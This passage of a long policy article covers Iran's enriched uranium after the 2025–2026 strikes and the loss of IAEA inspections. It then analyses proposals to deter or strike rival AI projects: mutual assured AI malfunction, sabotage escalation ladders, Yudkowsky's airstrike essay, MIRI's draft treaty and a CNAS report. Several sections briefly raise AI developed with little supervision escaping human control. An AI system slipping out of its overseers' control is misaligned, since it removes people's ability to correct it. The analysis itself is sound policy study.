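| Up to 20% | 184.1 kg | 157 kg | 260 | Under 4 months |
| Up to 60% | 440.9 kg | 49 kg | 62 | Under 4 weeks |

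The bombing destroyed thousands of centrifuges, but a country that has kept its 60 percent uranium needs fewer than 200 to make enough weapons-grade material for its first bomb. They would fit in a small building. Iran might not need any centrifuges, because a bomb can use 60 percent uranium directly, though such a bomb would be larger, heavier and harder to deliver.

An attacker would have to destroy more than 90 percent of this stock to leave Iran with less than one bomb's worth. If the strikes destroyed half, Iran still has enough for about five bombs.

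Nobody outside Iran knows how much of the 60 percent enriched uranium survived. The Arms Control Association thinks the stock probably survived the June 2025 strikes. Grossi said in March 2026 that the IAEA believed a significant amount was in the Isfahan tunnels. The 2025 strikes sealed the tunnel entrances but probably did not collapse the tunnels. Iran would still have to convert the gas to metal, shape a core and build a working explosive package around it. The strikes hit the metal facility and killed some of the people who might have done this work, so a weapon would take longer than the time in the table.

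### The inspectors locked out

IAEA inspectors were in Iran when the attack began on 13 June 2025. The agency stopped its work in Iran that day and withdrew the inspectors by the end of the month for their safety. It aims to check a stock of highly enriched uranium every month, because a state might turn it into a weapon in that time. By late July, the check of Iran's stock was already overdue, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026).

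Iran continued some cooperation. Inspectors returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant in August, and in September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on procedures covering all declared facilities and material. Britain, France and Germany had already started the process for restoring UN sanctions suspended under the 2015 deal. The old Security Council resolutions, which require Iran to halt all enrichment, came back into force on 28 September. Iran calls their return void. On 20 November, the IAEA's board demanded information about the uranium, and Iran terminated the Cairo agreement the same day, ten weeks after it was made.

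By late February 2026 inspectors had visited every declared facility that the attacks had not hit, except an unfinished power station with no nuclear material. Iran did not let them into the bombed sites or report on the uranium there. It argued that the attacks and continuing threats made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Grossi answered that Iran could not make its treaty duties conditional on the removal of threats.

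The enrichment plant Iran declared on the eve of the war is a particular worry. Inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing began, and Iran has never rescheduled the inspection. The IAEA offered to start by examining the plant's design at the Tehran headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organization, which would not have required inspectors to enter a bombed site, but Iran did not agree. In November 2026 the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats have said they believe the plant is in the Isfahan tunnels.

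Satellites have replaced only a little of what inspectors used to see. In early February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that it had seen regular vehicle traffic at the tunnels where Iran had stored its uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent, as well as activity at Natanz and Fordow. It could not tell what any of this activity was for, since a truck at a tunnel entrance could be clearing rubble or removing enough uranium for several bombs.

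### The war of 2026

The United States and Iran resumed indirect negotiations in Geneva on 17 February 2026 and met again on 26 February, with Grossi advising on verification. They had arranged technical talks in Vienna for the week of 2 March. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and their first strikes killed Khamenei.

Nuclear sites were only some of the targets in this war. The IAEA tracked the damage mainly through satellite images and reports from Iran:

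- At Natanz, the attackers damaged the entrance buildings of the underground enrichment plant by 3 March. Iran reported more attacks on the site on 12 and 21 March.
- At Khondab, Iran reported an attack on 27 March, which severely damaged the heavy water plant.
- At Bushehr, Iran reported attacks on the power plant's site on four dates in March and April. One structure about 350 meters from the reactor was damaged.

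Bushehr was the most dangerous of these because it is an operating reactor full of radioactive fuel, the kind of target Israel said in 1981 it wanted to avoid. The IAEA (2026) found no rise in radiation after the first days of strikes. The fighting later put reactors in the United Arab Emirates at risk. The IAEA (2026) told its board in June that a drone strike on 17 May had damaged electrical equipment at the Barakah nuclear plant, which had to use backup diesel generators.

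Striking the entrances at Natanz made it harder for Iran to recover equipment from the halls but could do little more damage to machines that earlier strikes had probably wrecked. The uranium enriched to 60 percent was still somewhere Iran could reach or dig its way to. The second bombing campaign left outsiders no more certain where it was than the first had.

Iran's retaliation went much further than in 2025. It attacked targets in Gulf states that host American forces, including commercial data centers, and closed the Strait of Hormuz to most shipping. The United States blockaded Iranian ports. After talks stalled in June, the United States launched new airstrikes and Iran fired on Bahrain, Kuwait and Jordan, according to AP's *US launches new strikes on Iran, which fires back at Gulf states* (2026). The two sides then agreed to a ceasefire, but Araghchi says fighting resumed 15 days later.

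### The referral and the stalled talks

After the second attack, Iran stopped admitting inspectors even to undamaged sites, except Bushehr. Inspectors visited Bushehr on 1–3 June and 12–15 September. According to the think tank FDD (2026), Russia, which supplies Bushehr's fuel, insisted that inspections continue there. FDD also argues that the war does not release Iran from its safeguards duties.

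On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. China, Russia and Niger voted against. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the board acted after Iran refused to engage over the bombed sites. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026) attributes the referral to the older dispute over undeclared uranium. Iran has not satisfied the agency on either issue.

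The referral is unlikely to lead to new penalties, because China and Russia can veto them. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called it "an exercise in futility" (AFP, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'*, 2026). Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, accused the attackers of disrupting the inspections and then using the disruption against Iran. Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, made the same complaint in November (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Tehran of "stonewalling" that week (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

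Iran's complaint is fair about what ended the inspections. Inspectors were at work, and a visit to the new plant had been agreed, until Israel attacked. The complaint is a weaker defense of what Iran did afterward, because Iran could have reported where the uranium was without letting anyone into a damaged building. Iran may have feared that such a report would give Israel and the United States a list of targets. That is a real reason to withhold it, but a government that had moved the uranium to build a bomb would give the same reason.

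Negotiations were still deadlocked over Iran's enriched uranium stockpile in late November. The United States demanded written guarantees that Iran would eliminate the stockpile and not resume enrichment, according to Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile*. Araghchi said Iran would negotiate over the 60 percent uranium but would not send it abroad, and asked what the point of an agreement would be "if it is violated two months later and war resumes".

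CBS News' *Iran vows to break stalemate in 9-month war* reports that on 1 December Trump said the United States no longer needed an agreement and that the blockade was sufficient pressure. Three days later he said new Israeli strikes would "make sense" once Israel had formed a government, and Iran's top security official called the country's seven conditions for reopening the strait non-negotiable, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*. Trump has put off a decision on further action until the new year.

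### A crippled program or a hidden one

Supporters of the strikes can point out that without them, at 36 kilograms a month, Iran would have produced roughly 600 more kilograms of 60 percent uranium between June 2025 and November 2026, enough for about 14 more bombs. Iran lost its main conversion plant, much of its centrifuge industry and some of its best weapons scientists. Supporters can also cite Grossi's observation that Iran has not tried to rebuild the bombed plants. Iran did not reveal a bomb during nine months of war, though it would presumably have had good reason to if it had secretly built one.

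Fourteen additional bombs matter less than the first, though, and Iran already had enough uranium for that one. Critics argue that because of the strikes, nobody can find a stock that inspectors could previously measure to within a few kilograms. Iran's options now resemble Saddam Hussein's after 1981, except that Iran starts with enriched uranium and a trained workforce. Inspections before the strikes were less reliable than the critics' comparison suggests, because inspectors had not seen a centrifuge workshop for more than four years. That gap makes losing track of the uranium worse, because Iran may have spare centrifuges that nobody has counted, and a single cascade would be enough to enrich the uranium for a bomb.

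Israel's intelligence services are a partial substitute. They knew where the scientists slept, and Iran has to assume that they would notice an attempt to dig out the uranium and enrich it. The risk of being caught may explain the lack of rebuilding better than the physical damage does. But as Schelling argued, a threat works only if the target believes it will escape harm by complying. That is hard for Iran to believe after Israel attacked two days before a scheduled round of talks in 2025, and the United States and Israel attacked two days after one in 2026.

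The attacks also killed Khamenei, and US intelligence had attributed the absence of a weapons program to a decision he made. By November members of Iran's parliament were openly debating a change in nuclear doctrine. Iranian officials still deny wanting a bomb, and no public evidence shows that the new leadership has ordered one. The strikes gave Iran less capacity to enrich uranium but a stronger motive to build a weapon. Only a count of the uranium in the Isfahan tunnels would show which effect is larger, and Iran refuses to allow one until the war ends.

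## Deterrence by threatened sabotage: mutual assured AI malfunction

Years of threats failed to make Iran give up enrichment. Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in March 2025, states would threaten rival AI projects early and clearly enough that nobody has to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and colleagues predict that great powers will sabotage any rival close to superintelligence. They advise governments to accept that their own projects are vulnerable to sabotage and to keep the situation as stable as they can, though a reader could accept the prediction and reject the advice.

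### Why rivals would attack, and why they could

The argument starts from the possibility that a small lead in AI could quickly become a large one. Hendrycks and colleagues think the most likely cause is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. A country a few months ahead could then gain years' worth of progress before its rivals caught up. The danger to rivals comes from the size of the gap, so if the leading countries stayed at similar levels of AI development, they would have little reason to attack one another.

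A developer attempting a recursion would have to give AI systems a lot of freedom and little supervision. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that this raises the risk that nobody will be able to control the result. Allies would then have as much cause for alarm as enemies. If the developer did keep control, its rivals would face Fearon's commitment problem. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt, for example, that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would reassure Russia.

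The argument requires that rivals be able to stop the project as well as want to. Developers can't easily bury frontier data centers as Iran buried Fordow, because the buildings are too large and give off too much heat. The supply chain for the best chips is fragile, and security at most AI companies is lax. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that a developer needs to stay ahead. For these reasons, Hendrycks and colleagues advise Washington against a secret crash program to build superintelligence, which they expect rivals would find and sabotage.

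Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang conclude that MAIM already describes the position of the AI powers, whether or not anyone adopts it as a policy. Barnett and Scher also think such a standoff may be the default. The evidence for this is thin so far. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis asks why governments aren't already threatening or sabotaging AI projects, beyond restricting exports. One possible answer is that no government yet believes a rival is close to superintelligence. If so, calling the standoff the default is a prediction about what governments will do once they believe a rival is close.

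### The escalation ladder

An escalation ladder is a list of hostile steps, ordered from mild to severe, that states use to signal and limit a conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a five-step ladder and call attacks on AI projects "maiming attacks".

| Step | What the attacker does | What the target is likely to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Finds out what the rival is building and how far along it is | Usually nothing |
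| Covert sabotage | Quietly degrades the project, as Stuxnet did at Natanz | Faults or disappointing results that could be accidents |
| Overt cyberattack | Visibly disrupts data centers or the services they depend on | An obvious attack, perhaps without proof of who did it |
| Kinetic attack | Physically destroys AI infrastructure | An act of war |
| Wider hostilities | Threatens or attacks targets unrelated to AI | A conflict that is no longer about one project |

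They think kinetic attacks would probably be unnecessary. Starting with a mild measure gives the target a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether that is enough. Hendrycks and Khoja add that when talks fail, a state can use an early attack to signal that a rival has crossed a line.

Covert sabotage is a poor deterrent because the target may not recognize it. A developer that blames its own software for a failed training run, as Iran's engineers could blame themselves for failures at Natanz, has not been warned. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the risk of sabotage can deter even if nobody can prove who was responsible. That is true, but the developer still has to suspect sabotage, so the quietest attacks may delay a project without deterring anyone.

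### Measures to keep the standoff stable

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to tell one another in advance which activities would provoke which responses. A threat tied to especially risky work, such as fully automated AI research, gives a developer a reason to choose a safer method. They also want data centers built far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a war.

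Their most counterintuitive advice to states is not to harden AI projects against sabotage in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. A developer that makes its data centers invulnerable may appear to be preparing to break away from everyone else. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defenses partly for a similar reason, since a country that could block retaliation might be tempted to strike first.

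A project that is vulnerable to a superpower can also be vulnerable to others. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend security that would stop terrorists and disloyal employees but not necessarily a determined great power. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, which would make the standoff dangerously unstable.

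The last measure is inspection. States could verify where advanced chips are, or use AI systems to examine a rival's code and report only whether it complies with an agreed limit. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls the argument circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish violations that it needs inspections to detect. Hendrycks and Khoja would start with espionage and add inspections later, which avoids the circularity if spies can learn enough to make the first threats credible.

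### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is modeled on mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither side launches a nuclear attack because the other could still destroy it in reply. Under MAIM, rivals threaten to stop an AI project before it succeeds, which is deterrence by denial rather than by threat of punishment. The aim is to deter rivals from building an AI system, whereas MAD deters them from using weapons that both sides already have.

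The closer nuclear parallel is therefore the campaign against Iran's program, a comparison Hendrycks and Khoja also make. They call the campaign preemption, though it is preventive. Israel's policy toward reactors in hostile states is another parallel, and it did not keep Syria from starting to build one.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (April 2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy compare MAIM with MAD. They say MAD works because a nuclear launch is unmistakable, visible in time and easy to attribute, and because both sides understand the consequences. They think MAIM lacks all four features. They are also unsure whether, under MAIM, the ability to respond would survive a first attack, the response would work, and the technology would stay under human control.

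Hendrycks and Khoja answer that much of this applies only to retaliation. A state that acts first doesn't need to have an arsenal that can survive an attack or to know who attacked it. They are right about both points. But a clear trigger, early warning and a reliable attack matter at least as much for denial as for retaliation, because the target loses little if an attempt at denial fails.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) formalizes this contrast. Let *D* be the damage from nuclear war, *I* the cost of attacking and π the probability that a first strike disarms the enemy. A first strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. Greater damage from war raises this threshold and so strengthens deterrence. With *I* = 1 and π = 0.5, the threshold rises from 12 when *D* is 10 to 102 when *D* is 100.

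In the model's AI race, the size of the disaster makes no difference, because a state that waits doesn't make a catastrophe any less likely. Its rival may cause the same one. MAIM is meant to change this by letting the state that waits also stop its rival.

### When a threat of sabotage deters

Suppose a government gains *V* if its AI project succeeds and loses *C* if a rival stops it. Holding back is worth zero. The rival detects the project in time with probability *d*, and its sabotage then succeeds with probability *s*, so the project fails with probability *ds*. On average, going ahead is worth (1 − *ds*)*V* − *dsC*. The government does better to hold back when that is negative, which means:

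*ds* > *V*/(*V* + *C*)

If *V* is 10, the product of the detection and success probabilities must exceed 0.83 when *C* is 2 and 0.5 when *C* is 10. A rival with an 80% chance of detecting the project and a 70% chance of then stopping it reaches 0.56, which is enough only when *C* is 10. Better spying alone would not be enough when *C* is 2, since even perfect detection would raise the product only to 0.7.

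*Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) derives the same condition for an alliance facing an attacker, with the reliability of the alliance's response in place of *ds*.

The condition also makes precise an objection from three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, a government that halts its own project loses essentially as much as one whose project is sabotaged, because both lose the program. On that view, *C* is only the money and time wasted before the attack. If *C* is 0.5, the product must exceed 0.95, and if *C* is zero, the gamble is worth taking unless sabotage is certain.

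Holding back may also leave a government worse off, since a rival might go ahead in secret. If the government expects to lose *F* by holding back, the threshold rises to (*V* + *F*)/(*V* + *C*). With *V* and *C* both at 10 and *F* at 4, the product must exceed 0.7, so 0.56 is no longer enough. Once *F* is as large as *C*, no threat of sabotage can make restraint the better choice. Inspections would help by reassuring each government that its rival is holding back too.

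Fear of losing control of the AI lowers the threshold for deterrence. Suppose a government sees a 30 percent chance that completing the project would end in a disaster it values at −20. The project is then worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20, or 1, and with *C* at 2 the product only has to exceed a third. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that each choose to race or pause, and it allows the costs of winning to outweigh the benefits. Threats of sabotage therefore work best on a government that already has doubts about building superintelligence, and less well on one that is confident it can control the result, which is the government they most need to deter.

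These figures show which facts matter most to the dispute, but they can't be used to judge whether MAIM would work, because nobody can measure *V* or *C* for superintelligence.

### Whether the line is clear enough

MIRI sets out seven conditions for successful deterrence, drawn partly from Mazarr's earlier work, and finds problems with most of them.

| Condition | MIRI's assessment of MAIM |
|---|---|
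| A rival can't do the forbidden thing without crossing the red line | A line at automated research comes very late |
| The other side can monitor the line | Doubtful, even for the developers themselves |
| The threat states the line clearly | Progress is gradual, with no obvious moment of violation |
| The attacker is able to carry out the threat | It could probably delay a project but not stop it |
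| The attacker is willing to carry it out | Uncertain for overt attacks, though starting with small steps may help |
| The threatened cost outweighs the gain | Probably not, without threats that go beyond AI |
| The target responds to costs and benefits | Caution could help deterrence, but fear and ambition could defeat it |

As an example of a red line, Hendrycks has suggested thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. MIRI objects that a state reacting at that point would have almost no margin for error. An earlier line is hard to draw because AI abilities advance together. A model that is better at programming is usually also better at AI research, and developers can improve it further after training. A rival could also progress in steps that are each too small to justify an attack.

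Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to act. They also argue that a threat need not be precise to deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the US power grid.

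That example is weaker than it looks, because rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone. Everyone also notices a blackout, so only the response is ambiguous. With gradual automation of research, the two sides could disagree about whether anything forbidden had happened. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that states can't reliably observe one another's progress, which would add to this difficulty.

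MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at advanced chip production or the concentration of computing power in data centers. These are easier to monitor, but a line there would prevent advanced AI altogether, including the uses that Hendrycks and colleagues want to permit. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that states could adopt earlier lines if inspections made them enforceable. The two sides agree that an earlier line would be easier to enforce but differ over how much useful AI a government should give up to get one.

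### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

A maiming attack is an act of aggression against a powerful state, which can threaten to respond. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. The attacker's willingness to attack therefore becomes a third factor in the condition above. If the developer thinks there is a 70 percent chance that its rival would dare to attack, the product falls from 0.56 to 0.39, which is no longer enough to deter the developer even when *C* is 10.

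Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the basic threat "just isn't credible" because neither the United States nor China could carry it out without nuclear weapons. MIRI reports that in tabletop exercises the two countries often slowed each other's AI projects through sabotage, but Abecassis had not seen a game in which this stopped AI development. These games are weak evidence because they reflect the assumptions of the people who design and play them, but the results are consistent with the wider objection that developers could repair the damage.

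An attacker that can't reliably stop a project could instead threaten something worse, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI. This raises *C*, but it also shifts the strategy from denial to punishment, which MIRI considers less stable and more likely to escalate. Hendrycks and colleagues put wider hostilities at the top of their escalation ladder, so their proposal already includes some punishment.

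Hendrycks and Khoja's best reply is that sabotage could be worthwhile even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence. A developer that expects attacks has to spend money on defenses, and one that keeps going despite warnings reveals its intentions. They think this would normally deter rivals, but delaying a determined rival is a more modest goal than keeping any state from trying.

They also reject the charge that the threat is aggressive, arguing that the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor. They expect international norms to come to reflect this, much as MAD became accepted though people in 1930 would have found it absurd. Wildeford and Delaney note that governments today regard training an AI model as normal and missile strikes on data centers as unacceptable. Norms could change, but a government that acted before they did would have trouble justifying itself.

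Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, tries to put a number on the forecast. ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence.) He assumes that the United States leads in AI and China considers sabotage, and gives his own probability for each step:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence: 70 percent.
- China then attacks in ways that delay American AI development by at least six months: 60 percent.
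- The United States backs down instead of risking a world war: 60 percent.

Multiplied together, these estimates give about 25 percent. The result is sensitive to small changes in them, since 80 percent at each step would give 51 percent. Delaney also notes that the steps affect one another, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate.

Delaney thinks whether such a standoff is desirable depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely developers are to make superintelligence safe without extra time, and how one feels about sharing the future with China. Someone who thinks safety is nearly impossible without a long pause might accept a real risk of war to get one, while someone more worried about nuclear war or Chinese influence would not, and more evidence about sabotage would not settle their disagreement.

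### Models and rival strategies from 2026

Several later papers model the AI race as a game between two states. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting against the other, though both would be better off if they cooperated. In this game, the United States and China end up sabotaging each other, even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Adding AI-enabled superweapons, repeated rounds and preemptive strikes makes the contest less stable. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes the growing risks of misuse and loss of control.

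Root's result supports the forecast that states will turn to sabotage, but gives little support to the advice. In his first game, sabotage is a bad outcome that both sides are stuck with, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat alone will be enough.

Other researchers would rather make sabotage harder. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States should make its AI industry more resilient and prepare for adversaries with advanced AI, regardless of who develops it first. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for the United States to declare that it will respond to the theft of model weights or attacks on AI infrastructure, for example with sanctions. If the United States followed this advice, it would be trying to deter the attacks that MAIM depends on.

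Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, instead look for ways to remove the motive for an attack. They want the United States to persuade its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. An adversary has reason to fear this only if it believes that AI can deliver overwhelming dominance, that the United States is on course to achieve that dominance, and that Washington would use it against the adversary. If an adversary thought the first condition was 50% likely, and each later one 50% likely given those before it, it would put the chance of all three at one in eight. A modest reassurance might then be enough to prevent an attack.

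Reassurance is hardest when the adversary is sure that the United States alone will have powerful AI. Once a country dominates the world, it might face few consequences for breaking its earlier promises, even if breaking them seems damaging today. The leaders who made those promises might also have left office or changed their minds. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the instructions that govern AI models, and building hardware that keeps AI systems from gaining certain abilities. They think credible restraint may be achievable even in this case, but only with major policy changes and technical breakthroughs.

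## Proposals to strike data centers: treaty enforcement and contingency plans

Hendrycks and colleagues hope that threats of sabotage will make attacks on AI projects unnecessary. Other writers have planned for attacks, with different aims. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wants an international ban on superintelligence that governments would enforce by bombing a data center if nothing else worked. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wants the US government to study how it might stop China from developing powerful AI first. Countries that joined Yudkowsky's ban would have given up superintelligence themselves, while the United States in Stokes's scenario would still be competing to develop powerful AI.

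### Yudkowsky's essay in TIME

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI developers to pause the training of their most powerful models for six months. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023), an essay in TIME, argued that this was far too little and called on governments to shut down all large clusters of GPUs, the chips used to train AI. Governments would also cap the compute anyone could use for training, lower the cap as algorithms improved, and track every GPU sold, with no exemptions for militaries. If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, governments should fear a broken moratorium more than a war, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

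The essay also argued that governments should rank preventing human extinction from AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that allied nuclear states should be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to make large training runs less likely.

The press concentrated on the nuclear passage. Vice's headline was *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, which replaces "extinction" with "developing advanced AI". Yudkowsky expects advanced AI to cause extinction, so for him the two are nearly the same, but most readers would not assume so. He has since said that he was describing force by governments under an agreement, not a nuclear first strike or violence by individuals.

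On the Effective Altruism Forum, a defender of the essay made a similar distinction, writing that support for treaties "with teeth" did not justify every other extreme idea. A critic replied that Yudkowsky had gone well beyond treaties, since the airstrikes he proposed could hit countries that had never signed one.

Another reader, in a discussion on the forum LessWrong, thought the dispute came down to probabilities. If the risk of catastrophe is about 1 percent, the proposal is "deranged", and if it is 50 percent or more, almost everyone would support drastic measures. A simple calculation shows how far this is right. Suppose an outsider's project would cause extinction with probability *p* if left alone, a strike would prevent this with probability *s*, and the strike would start a nuclear war with probability *q*. Let *L* be the harm of that war as a fraction of the harm of extinction.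 The strike reduces expected harm when:

*ps* > *qL*

If *s* is 0.5, *q* is 0.05 and *L* is 0.4, a strike is worthwhile when *p* exceeds 4 percent. But *p* is the risk from one project, so someone who puts the overall risk from superintelligence at 50 percent might put *p* well below 1 percent for a new cluster in a country far behind the leaders. Bombing that cluster would then be worthwhile only if it also discouraged others from building their own.

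### From the essay to a draft treaty

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and put a draft treaty on the book's website. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a similar agreement on behalf of MIRI's governance team in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Both drafts develop the essay's line about airstrikes into a procedure.

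Under *Article XII* of the book's treaty, a member may act on "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is working toward superintelligence in breach of the treaty's rules, or is about to. The target does not have to have signed the treaty. In the MIRI version, the rules ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps of training) and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22 FLOP. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a monitored facility.

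From the outset, those limits would forbid training that many companies now do routinely. Scher and colleagues estimate that two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, each took four or five times as much training as the draft would allow. The trigger also requires that the work be aimed at superintelligence, but the draft does not explain how to tell an ambitious company from a dangerous one. The state that wants to act makes the first judgment.

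That state also decides whether to attack. Article XII does not require prior permission, but an Executive Council reviews the action afterward and can find that it was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the council would at first consist of the United States and China and would decide by unanimous consensus. If reviews follow that rule, neither country could be found at fault without its own consent.

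Except in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations", members must try other measures before they use force:

- trade restrictions or economic sanctions
- restrictions on assets
- visa bans
- an appeal to the UN Security Council

After that, they may sabotage a project by cyberattack, seize chips, or destroy hardware in a military attack. The exception for urgent cases weakens the requirement to go slowly when a mistake would be most dangerous, because a government that believes a rival is close to superintelligence will think it has no time for sanctions.

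The attacker must publicly identify its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and may not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. Other members promise not to treat such an attack as a provocation or to retaliate. A country outside the treaty has made no such promise, so it could still retaliate if attacked. The draft calls these attacks "pre-emptive" and justifies them as self-defense, although most would be preventive in the usual sense. Whether consenting to such a clause makes a strike lawful is a separate question.

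### Stokes's scenario exercise

CNAS published *Superpowers and AGI*, by Stokes, a former White House official, on 27 August 2026. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that performs at a human level on a wide variety of tasks. Stokes examines how AGI would affect competition between the United States and China if it were imminent or already existed. He doesn't predict whether or when it will arrive.

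The summary makes nine recommendations. One is a scenario exercise to work out how and in what circumstances Washington might act to keep China from building AGI. Another is to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. Stokes also wants diplomatic channels with China that cover AGI. The summary does not mention airstrikes, and one of its arguments weakens the case for them. Stokes argues that AGI would not automatically make a country dominant, because its government would still have to turn the technology into wealth or military power and might fail. In the bargaining model of preventive war, a smaller expected shift in power makes an attack less attractive.

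Press coverage a week later was almost entirely about bombing. The headline of TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* attributes that proposal to Stokes, but in the passage the article quotes, he warns that kinetic attacks are "the most dangerous" option, with "the most escalation risk".

The coverage also differs on what Stokes recommends. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, reports that a "laggard state" *could* "try to sabotage the leading state's AGI systems", while TechRadar quotes the same words as something the United States *should* do. Wilkins's version reads like a list of options for whichever country is behind, whether the United States or China. That fits the summary better, since one of its four phases is a world in which only one of the two states has AGI. Both outlets wrote that Stokes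 treats AGI as inevitable, although he says he is not making that judgment.

Press accounts of a military option did have a basis, however. At an online event about the report, Stokes said US agencies, including the Defense Department and the National Security Agency, should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. That assessment would fall far short of a decision to attack, and governments plan for many wars they never fight. But it would produce a list of possible targets and some idea of how much evidence would justify a strike.

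CNAS has sometimes treated military preemption as a planning problem, but a December 2025 CNAS commentary placed it at one end of the AGI debate, with a crash program to build AGI at the other. The commentary recommended humility because nobody knows whether AGI is possible.

China replied through Global Times, a state-run newspaper. Its editorial said that talk of using armed force against civilian infrastructure was "indistinguishable from terrorism" and warned against one nuclear power attacking another. If governments can label data centers a strategic threat, it argued, they can do the same to chip plants, power grids and communications hubs. The editorial also noted CNAS's close ties to the US government. CNAS co-founder Kurt Campbell later coordinated Indo-Pacific policy at the White House.

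The editorial misread at least one of Stokes's remarks. He had said that policymakers should "work backwards from the science to the policy implications", as an earlier generation did with nuclear weapons, and the newspaper presented this as an admission that he had been seeking political influence all along. But a state newspaper's reading is some evidence that Beijing might see a US exercise as preparation for an attack, which would make it harder to hold the talks with China that Stokes himself recommends.

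### Whether an agreement needs force behind it

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt on anyone else, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The countries that stopped would have given up their lead and gained little safety.

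A country outside the agreement can damage it long before building anything dangerous. MIRI's governance team describes how that country's companies could undercut competitors that pay for inspections, hire away researchers, or host secret work for a member that wants to cheat. The main argument for enforcement is that without it, governments may doubt they can stop the outsider, and some may leave and join the race even if they would rather keep the agreement.

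MIRI's plan gives bombing a small role and relies mainly on denying chips to outsiders, since American companies design most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed for the most advanced ones. Countries that join would get technical help and access to supervised computing clusters, while those that stay out would face import bans on their AI services and the chips they already own would gradually wear out.

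This would become harder over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and their draft requires no monitoring below that level. The treaty's technical body could keep lowering the thresholds, but it would have to watch more and smaller clusters. For this reason the draft also restricts research on better algorithms.

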